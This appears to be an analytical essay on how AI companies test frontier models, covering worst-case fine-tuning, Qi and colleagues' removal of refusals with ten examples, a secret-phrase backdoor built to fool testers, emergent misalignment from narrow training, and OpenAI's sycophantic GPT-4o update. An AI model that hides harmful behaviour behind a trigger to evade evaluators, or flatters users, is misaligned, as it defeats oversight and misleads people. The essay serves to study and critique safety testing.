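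Cybersecurity training improved the model very little. After the model practised on 264 hacking puzzles, its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to ending refusals and to better use of a web browser. Neither change helped much with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and browsing was rarely useful for them. It failed at them mainly through general faults, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach, which it had already been trained extensively to correct. In this case, a helpful-only version with a good browser would have shown testers most of what the worst-case version showed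 them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That seems a fair reading of the scores, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their software was simple, and they did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in ability to the release version.

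The researchers point out a further weakness in the comparison with other open models. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so its release added little. But successive companies could each justify a small improvement this way and together bring open models to "High". In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues still judged every model they had evaluated to be well below "High" in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reached "Critical".

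### Refusals undone by ten examples

Removing a model's refusals takes far less than the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, published in October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safety training of two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune, and the other was a small version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. They wrote 330 harmful requests in eleven categories and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

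| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

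Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, several orders of magnitude below the 1 per cent of training cost that Anthropic's policy had allowed for a month earlier. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data stopped none of these runs.

The last two rows matter more to an ordinary business because nobody designed the training examples in them to do harm. A company that trained a model on these examples to make it more useful would make it several times as likely to give a fully harmful answer, and would have no reason to suspect it.

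Qi and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data. Adding a hundred refusals to the hundred harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. Adding a thousand to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still four times the original 5.5. Testing the finished model can miss harmful behaviour. The researchers made a version that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of requests in a normal test, but to 63.3 per cent when the request contained a secret phrase. A customer could use the same method to deceive the company's testers.

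These figures measure how readily a model answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have helped much with a weapon even if it never refused. Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI learned of the results before publication, so it had a chance to tighten its service. But newer safety training has not solved the problem for models with public weights. In 2025, OpenAI used its latest methods to train gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, and its own researchers still removed nearly all the refusals.

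### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A fine-tuned model can also keep its refusals and go wrong in other ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also began to give violent advice and assert that AI should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

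To find the cause, the researchers trained comparison models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with a user who openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models misbehaved in a similar way. The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent intention had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the original model learned something about the kind of assistant that would insert flaws into a user's code without saying so.

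Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and training that rewarded a model for cheating its grader. The cheating case resembles the fault in Heron's badly graded coding tasks, and a company could introduce such a fault by accident. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and made it less honest on a separate test.

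An ordinary safety test could easily miss this. The models trained on insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a company that checked only for refusals would have passed them. The wording of the question also matters. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for a reply in the form of code, and some models gave them only then. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found the effect broad but uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers, and such predictions might one day help testers choose what to ask.

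Results also depend on when in training the model is tested. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, on the same code and tested a checkpoint every ten steps. The model began writing insecure code before step 40, but the broader misbehaviour became distinguishable only after that step. A tester who examined the checkpoint at step 30 would have found insecure code but no sign of the broader misbehaviour.

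The evidence is limited. The main test used eight questions chosen to bring out the behaviour, and a model that praises tyranny when asked about dinner guests would not necessarily act on that view. The researchers describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. But nobody had predicted it from the training data, which is a good reason to test a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning it on a narrow task.

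### Ordinary fine-tuned versions, tested again

In 2026 several groups tested the kind of fine-tuned model that hospitals, law firms and other businesses use. In the largest study, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions. They found that harmless fine-tuning often caused large changes in measured safety, and that a model often improved on one test but got worse on another. They concluded that testing the base model (here, the model before the customer's fine-tuning) cannot replace testing the version in use.

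Fine-tuning a model for medicine makes it less safe more often than it makes it safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares five families of medical model with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, which shows that medical fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce safety. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, adds a sixth family, II-Medical. Its version with 8 billion weights scored 4.50 for safety against 5.60 for the original, and its 32-billion version scored 4.85 against 6.40. In total, four of the six families became less safe, but the tests differ too much for this to be a reliable rate.

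Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes open models of up to 8 billion weights that researchers trained on 5,000 pairs of real customer-service messages about bookings. On average, the models firmly refused 42.6 per cent of a set of harmful requests before the training and less than 10 per cent after it. The decline was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that the effect of harmless training data also depended on the language it was translated into. In some combinations of training language and test language, models became four times as likely to comply with harmful requests, and the change did not correspond to their general ability. A business therefore could not tell whether its new model was still safe by checking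 that it still worked well.

Part of the disagreement between tests comes from the tests themselves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly after changes to the fine-tuning that should not have mattered. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) traces some of the confusion to models that can no longer answer properly. Training on yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions may leave a model unable to write a coherent paragraph. If it then answers a request for instructions with only "yes", one grader may count the answer as compliance and another as harmless.

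A rising safety score can mislead as well, because a model that refuses everything will do very well on a set of harmful requests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shared procedure for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. The procedure averages refusals over seven sets of harmful requests, and separately counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. It uses several sets because an earlier audit of published models found that results varied from test to test, even within one model family. Seth and colleagues think that whoever does the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the change. That is sensible, since the original developer may never see the new version, but it leaves the job to organizations such as hospitals and law firms, which may not know that fine-tuning can change how safely a model behaves.

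### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the ones that safety frameworks exist to control, and stronger models are not necessarily more robust. Betley and colleagues found broad misbehaviour nearly absent in weaker models, but present in a fifth of GPT-4o's answers and half of GPT-4.1's. II-Medical lost about 20 per cent of its safety score at 8 billion weights and 24 per cent at 32 billion. Two comparisons are too few to establish a general rule, but a company that tried a new training method on a small model and saw no harm would have weak grounds for skipping the test on its largest one.

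The trend may run in the opposite direction for ability. Davidson and colleagues found large gains in models with little post-training, while Wallace and colleagues found small gains, at least in hacking, in a model that had already had a lot of it. If this holds generally, worst-case fine-tuning matters most for early checkpoints and least for the release version. A new kind of training could change that. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning, for example, produced gains that testers in 2023 had no way to find.

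A finding of no gain also depends on how hard the tester tried. OpenAI's researchers had the company's own training tools, which few outside testers could match. Their result would be weak evidence about an attacker willing to make many more attempts. They estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking puzzles. That many tries would alert the owner of a live system, but someone searching published code for flaws in private could make them unnoticed.

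Testers can check their own skill with the method of Greenblatt and colleagues. A company could make a copy of its model, hide a known ability in the copy behind a password, and give the testers both the copy and the original. If the testers can't recover the ability, their failure to find one in the original is weak evidence that it has none. If they recover it but find nothing similar in the original, the company has some evidence that the original has no hidden ability of that kind, though an attacker with more money or better data might still teach it a new one.

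## How the promises were narrowed, October 2024 to April 2025

Between 15 October 2024 and 15 April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each rewrote their rules on which versions of a model to test and how often. The table compares the old rules with the new ones.

| Company and subject | Rule of 2023 or 2024 | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, growth in computation | a test after every 4-fold rise in effective compute, even in mid-training | a full assessment when a model is 4-fold above the last one fully assessed |
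| Anthropic, passage of time | every 3 months | after 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic, safety buffer | 6-fold | informal forecasts, no fixed figure |
| Google DeepMind, interval | every 6-fold rise and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "regularly" |
| OpenAI, interval | every 2-fold rise | none; a checkpoint only if forecasts suggest severe risk during development |
| OpenAI, worst-case fine-tuning | a version for each kind of misuse | depends on the access an attacker would have |

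### Anthropic's six months

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided testing into two steps. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if its results on automated tests in dangerous fields showed an improvement equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither was true, Anthropic did not have to test further, although its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who ran the policy, could still order a full assessment.

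Heron's October update came three months after Heron's release, so the old rule would have required a test. The new rule allowed its maker to release the update after only the preliminary check. Anthropic also removed the phrase about tests in mid-training. Such tests probably remained part of the policy, since Anthropic still planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but the policy no longer stated this explicitly.

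The full assessment became more demanding in one way. Under version 1.0, a model raised an alarm only if it passed certain tests, whereas version 2.0 requires Anthropic to make the case that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold. Anthropic must describe the most likely ways of misusing the model, test for the skills they need, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw those skills out, and forecast how results will change before the next round. If it can't make that case, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

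Anthropic also has to test models without safety training, on the assumption that someone may steal the weights. At a minimum, it fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, which produces a helpful-only version with good general skills. Anthropic promised only to "consider" what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning that version further.

Anthropic also dropped its old allowance for what thieves might do with a stolen model, which was set at 1 per cent of the training cost. It instead considers techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" and makes some allowance for customers who fine-tune the model or criminals who steal it. It acknowledges that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

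Anthropic gave its reasons in a change log, which it reprinted in version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic said it had replaced the 1 per cent rule and the sixfold buffer because specific methods can become outdated and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

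The complaint about the schedule is believable. Anthropic aims to finish a full assessment within about a month, so quarterly assessments would take up about a third of the year. The argument about the buffer is weaker. Outsiders can't check an informal forecast they never see, and a company that does not know how much margin it needs could still publish a cautious figure and revise it later.

The longer interval between tests could let a model outgrow the sixfold buffer. In defining a different threshold, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth a threefold rise in effective compute each year, which is about 1.3-fold over three months and 1.7-fold over six. Suppose a model narrowly avoids an alarm, and pretraining then raises its effective compute almost fourfold before the next test. With post-training gains included, the total rise would be about 5.3-fold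 on the old three-month schedule, within the buffer, but about 6.9-fold on the new six-month schedule, which exceeds it.

The six-month interval fits within the old buffer only if post-training adds less than 2.25-fold a year. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, suggested in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that threefold a year might be too high. Both views predate companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning for long reasoning, so the true figure may have risen since.

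### Three days late

Anthropic published version 2.0 together with its first review of how well it had followed version 1.0, in which it reported a few lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests when the policy was unclear about how to record such a change. Some of its evaluations had also left out standard ways of getting better answers, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best).

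Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process to track whether it followed them.

The weak elicitation was more serious than the three-day delay. The delay was about 3 per cent of the interval, but the gain Davidson and colleagues had estimated for chain-of-thought prompting on many tests would have used up the whole sixfold buffer.

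Stein-Perlman questioned Anthropic's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. He pointed out that the company had said in its report on Claude 3 that it expected to have missed a good deal of the model's ability. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy replied more cautiously that testers had missed a significant amount, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push it over, a claim Stein-Perlman had already accepted.

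Stein-Perlman's main objection was to the word "routinely". He wanted Anthropic to promise a full assessment at least every six months. The employee answered that the policy already promised this. Stein-Perlman disagreed. He argued that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic might make a preliminary check after five and a half months, find that six months had not yet passed, and not check again until seven and a half months. If the full assessment then took a month, it would finish eight and a half months after the last one.

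Another commenter said the old policy had set a deadline for finishing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take. On this reading, the new policy was meant to set when the tests start, and the extra delay was a drafting mistake. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months. He said he objected mainly because loose wording makes it hard to tell what a company has committed to, and therefore hard to compare it with other companies.

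He was right about the text. Anthropic could have fixed it with one sentence, but left the interval and the word "routinely" unchanged in version 2.1 and in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025.

Stein-Perlman considered six months acceptable for the time being. He expected that as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, he would become uncomfortable with a company relying on a months-old test instead of testing the final model. But he thought that testing every final model delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush.

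A commenter under Anthropic's announcement complained more broadly that Anthropic had replaced fixed triggers with the judgement of its own executives. Another reader checked the two policies and found that version 1.0 had not fixed its tests in advance either, and that under version 2.0 the chief executive could block a favourable report but could not simply declare a model safe. The commenter withdrew both points but still held that the conditions had become less objective. Version 1.0 had set a numerical threshold for self-replication, success on half of a set of tasks, and under version 2.0 reaching that threshold no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.

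### Google DeepMind's "regularly"

Google DeepMind removed its testing intervals in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 4 February 2025, and wrote instead that "we intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly". It would also test any of these models that might show an exceptional jump in ability and, "where appropriate", assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities before and during training. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had used nearly the same words to qualify their promise to test during training.

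Google DeepMind kept the idea of a safety buffer. Its early warning tests still have an alert threshold, a score that shows a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Setting that score requires estimating how much a model can improve between rounds, so the testers presumably still work with some interval. The company also said it might test more often, or change the alert threshold, if progress became too fast for the buffer.

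Its protection may therefore be no worse than before, since the old buffer left no margin. A buffer that staff adjust to the pace of progress could work better than a fixed one. But outsiders can't work out the margin from version 2.0, although they could from version 1.0.

Fine-tuning also became less prominent. Version 1.0 explicitly covered abilities that foreseeable fine-tuning could add. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind's testers try to give the model "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that their tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. Those augmentations could include fine-tuning, but the company no longer names it there. It also dropped the phrase about applying safeguards to a model's "descendants".

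In footnotes, Google DeepMind explained some of its other changes, such as removing autonomy as a separate area of risk, but not the new wording on intervals. Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), began by discussing stronger security.

### OpenAI and the attacker's access

OpenAI made the largest changes, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Its testers now try to estimate how much ability a particular kind of attacker could get out of the version OpenAI plans to release. They use the model's highest settings, the best scaffolding available, and a version that almost never refuses requests in the dangerous fields, which may mean training a separate helpful-only model. Any further steps depend on "the level of expected access", and OpenAI gives one example, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

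If Heron's maker followed this rule and sold Heron only through a website, an attacker could write clever prompts and build software around the model but could not retrain it. A helpful-only version with good tools would then be a fair stand-in for the attacker's setup. If the company published Heron's weights, anyone could train the model on virology, so the testers would have to train it on virology too.

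A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's servers falls between these cases. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that may bring a released model back within the framework, but it does not say whether testers must then fine-tune the model themselves. If tests are meant to reflect the access customers are expected to have, testers should do so, because a customer who can retrain the model has more control over it than one who can only write prompts.

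The rule doesn't fit theft well, because a thief would have the weights even if the company never meant to release them. Anthropic tells its testers to consider the possibility of theft when they decide how hard to test a model. OpenAI handles theft mainly through security, so its rule doesn't require worst-case fine-tuning for a model it intends to keep private.

In August 2025 OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, as the rule requires for released weights. METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025).

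### Checkpoints and derived versions

OpenAI no longer promises to test at each doubling of effective compute. It still describes testing "during development" as part of its general approach, but it commits to choosing "an appropriate checkpoint" to test only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. The old rule would have required at least 24 fine-tuned versions of Heron's successor during a 100-day run, while the new one could require none.

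A company that doesn't test checkpoints lacks the recent measurements a forecast needs, so it has to rely on the previous model or on rough signs such as training computation. If the new model improves faster than expected, the forecast won't show a need to test it. OpenAI also requires "High" models to have strong security while they are still in development. It can put that security in place on time only if it knows, or correctly guesses, that a model will reach "High" before training is over.

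For the "Critical" level, OpenAI planned to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards it would need. It had no model at that level in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it announced that Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

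Version 2 of the framework covers more than the old one in one important respect. In 2023, OpenAI used "deployment" to mean release outside the company. Now the framework also applies to AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Stein-Perlman welcomed this in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI also stated for the first time how it would treat derived versions of its models. The framework covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model does not reach "High" capability, versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless it has reason to believe their capability has risen significantly.

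For Heron Mini this is sensible, because a smaller copy of a model below the threshold will probably be below it too. The October update is a harder case because more reinforcement learning usually makes a model stronger, and if Heron was just under "High" in July, a modest gain could take it over the threshold. Finding out whether the gain was significant takes at least a quick test, which the footnote doesn't require.

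It is also unclear how the exemption applies after several updates. If OpenAI tests Heron, doesn't test the October update, and builds a January update from it, the January version comes from a model whose level nobody has determined. The exemption no longer applies on a strict reading, but on a looser one Heron's original result covers every later version built from it. Cases this ambiguous go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

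The exemption also depends only on a model's capabilities. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or bring out broad misbehaviour without making it more capable, as experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Betley and colleagues showed. OpenAI designed the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and relies on other policies for lesser harms.

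The same month, a dispute arose over which models needed a safety report. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with the same safety instructions it had used for GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

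For *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about the missing report. OpenAI pointed out that the framework covers only releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It also cited its 2023 policy of prioritizing models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

SplxAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's answer. The instructions had been written for the older model, results improved when SplxAI spent four or five hours writing new ones, and misbehavior by an AI financial adviser is much less dangerous than a biological weapon. But SplxAI expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI marketed it as a successor to GPT-4o. Those businesses would then be using a model that behaved differently, and OpenAI had not published a safety report to warn them.

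### What OpenAI dropped and what it disclosed

In its new framework, OpenAI dropped its general promise of worst-case fine-tuning for each kind of misuse and kept a narrower promise that depends on the attacker's access. It still requires its testers to use a helpful-only version. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models". This is easy to misread because "fine-tuned model" can mean a product or a testing tool, and OpenAI had never promised to test every fine-tuned product.

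None of the twelve entries in the change log at the end of version 2 mentions the dropped promise. The sixth comes closest, with OpenAI saying that it now provides "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and will consider a range of techniques to approximate what attackers could achieve. A reader who had not seen the 2023 text would take this for an addition. The log also omits the end of testing at every doubling.

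OpenAI introduced its list of changes with "Key changes include", so it never claimed that the list was complete, though it did include smaller matters such as giving less priority to safety drills. It also admitted that its old method of checking safeguards, which was to rerun the ability tests on the protected model, was "flawed". Anthropic was more open about what it gave up. Its October 2024 log names the three-month schedule, the 1 per cent rule and the sixfold buffer, and gives a reason for removing each.

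Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had argued for worst-case fine-tuning, noticed the omission and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Earlier, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he had praised OpenAI as the only company to promise such tests, but warned that there was limited evidence that it was carrying them out.

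His full position was milder than that phrase suggests. He said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and acknowledged that this had probably taken OpenAI a lot of work that wasn't strictly required. In remarks that CyberScoop quoted, he wrote that people can reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned versions need testing, and that it is better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. Either way, he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from its earlier promise.

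Adler's complaint is therefore mainly about disclosure, and the change log supports him on that point. Outsiders know to stop relying on a promise if the company withdraws it openly, but if the company does so without notice, people who remember the old text may still assume that the tests take place.

Stein-Perlman was blunter, writing that OpenAI had ignored the part of the promise about fine-tuned versions while it was in force. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI reported results from a fine-tuned GPT-4o in January 2025. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. Stein-Perlman made a similar point about audits, calling the new commitment weaker but more honest. In 2023, OpenAI had promised that independent outsiders would audit its evaluations, but under version 2 it brings them in only when it decides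 that a release warrants it.

Stein-Perlman thought the new framework was clearly better structured than the old one, but too vague to bind the company. He criticized OpenAI for treating its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, when a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to establish an upper bound. A company can get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer to allow for better elicitation, but OpenAI said only that it would take the uncertainty into account. He also preferred the 2023 framework on forecasting, which he thought OpenAI now hardly mentioned.

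### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main explanation was speed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". So that testing could keep up, it built a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and planned to support them with slower "deep dives" that may involve human experts, laboratory work or outside testers.

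Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests before release. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the warning levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model is below "High" without further testing. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI also promised periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things, but it did not say how often.

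This is a good reason to abandon a schedule based mainly on computation, which can miss gains from reinforcement learning. But faster improvement is also a reason to test more often during development. OpenAI could have based its schedule on time, as Anthropic had, or on gains in automated test scores, since automated tests take few enough resources to run on many checkpoints.

Speed also helps explain why OpenAI might not want to fine-tune every model for every kind of misuse, since that work needs special training data and experts, but OpenAI didn't make this argument. The only rationale it gives in the framework is that tests should match the attacker's access. OpenAI presents this as a description of the new method, without mentioning the promise that the method replaced.

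## When the tested version was not the released one

Companies usually keep training a model while testers work on it, so many published results come from an earlier checkpoint rather than the released model. Several disputes and experiments since December 2024 give some idea of how much this matters.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The company rated the model "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy. Readers of the system card noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI had released in September.

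An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon explained that OpenAI had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the release version was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and that the tests were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to measure its abilities precisely.

OpenAI did not tell readers this in the original *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024). It warned only that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had labelled a weaker model's results as o1's and published them as evidence that o1 was safe to release. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results belonged to which version, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

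OpenAI answered the question on 19 December, when it added a section to the online version of the card. It had run its own safety tests, such as those for refusals, on the release version. The dangerous-capability tests and the external red teaming had used a "near-final checkpoint". Mowshowitz had guessed the reverse, that OpenAI had run the refusal tests on the wrong version and that METR, which the card lists under external red teaming, had probably tested the final one. He had read the card closely enough to write a long review, so other readers were unlikely to get this right either.

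OpenAI said that the base model had stayed the same and that the changes after the near-final checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements" in following instructions and output formats. It had therefore determined that the earlier results still applied.

This argument is reasonable for knowledge of biology, since getting better at formatting answers does not teach a model virology. It is weaker for long tasks with tools. In METR's tests, o1 did about as well as people given two hours for each task, but METR judged that around 70 per cent of the model's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Better instruction-following could remove those failures. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at 40 per cent of tasks and 70 per cent of its failures are spurious, which is 42 per cent of all tasks. If later training that OpenAI could fairly call incremental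 turns half of those failures into successes, the release version will score 61 per cent, an increase of about half.

Mowshowitz doubted that o1 was "high" in any field. He worried more that the same mistakes would give a "medium" rating to a later model that really was "high". Before correcting the card, OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and according to a footnote in the corrected card, none of the results cover that version. The list of tested checkpoints does not include o1 pro, a version sold from the first day that uses more computation on each answer.

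The practice predates o1. For o1-preview, testers mostly wrote their jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) against earlier versions, and OpenAI then replayed them on the release version. Replaying old attacks shows whether they still work, but a real attacker would adapt to the new model.

### "Nearly identical"

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its next model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person testing the model called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* (2025). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints that it then trained further. According to The Decoder, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes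 Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests.

Both could be right. Two sets of weights may differ very little and still behave differently in one respect, so anyone calling them "nearly identical" needs to specify a property and a margin. OpenAI could have supported its reply by running the automated tests on both versions and publishing the scores. The tests would have to be fairly large, because if both versions answer about half of 100 independent questions correctly, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, that gap falls to about 4 points. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question would reduce it further.

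OpenAI released o3 later that month. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group had found that the model did not reach "High" in any of the three fields that the new Preparedness Framework tracks. That result is reassuring about o3 but can't settle the argument about checkpoints. If a checkpoint scores far below a threshold, the release version is probably below it too, even if the two are not very similar. Their similarity matters more when the checkpoint's score is close to the threshold.

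### Products that the rules did not catch

Some releases, including GPT-4.1, had no published safety report because of how their makers categorized them. OpenAI began selling deep research, its tool for long web searches, in February 2025, weeks before it published the safety report that described the tool as a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" version and had still not published a safety report for it by mid-April. An outsider can't tell from a missing report whether the company skipped the tests or only the report.

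An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is the more instructive case, because OpenAI later explained in detail what it had tested. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It published its account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the technical term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

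OpenAI made this GPT-4o update by combining many small changes that it had first tried separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial, but tests of the separate changes could not have revealed their combined effect. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

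OpenAI did test the combined version, however. It scored well on automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and went through safety checks, which mainly concerned harmful answers to malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who talked with the model, some of whom felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

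The update is therefore evidence that testing the exact release version is not enough. OpenAI did that but did not test for the right problem, and the A/B test could even have hidden the fault, since people tend to like flattery. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it separately admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

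### The snapshot that Apollo advised against releasing

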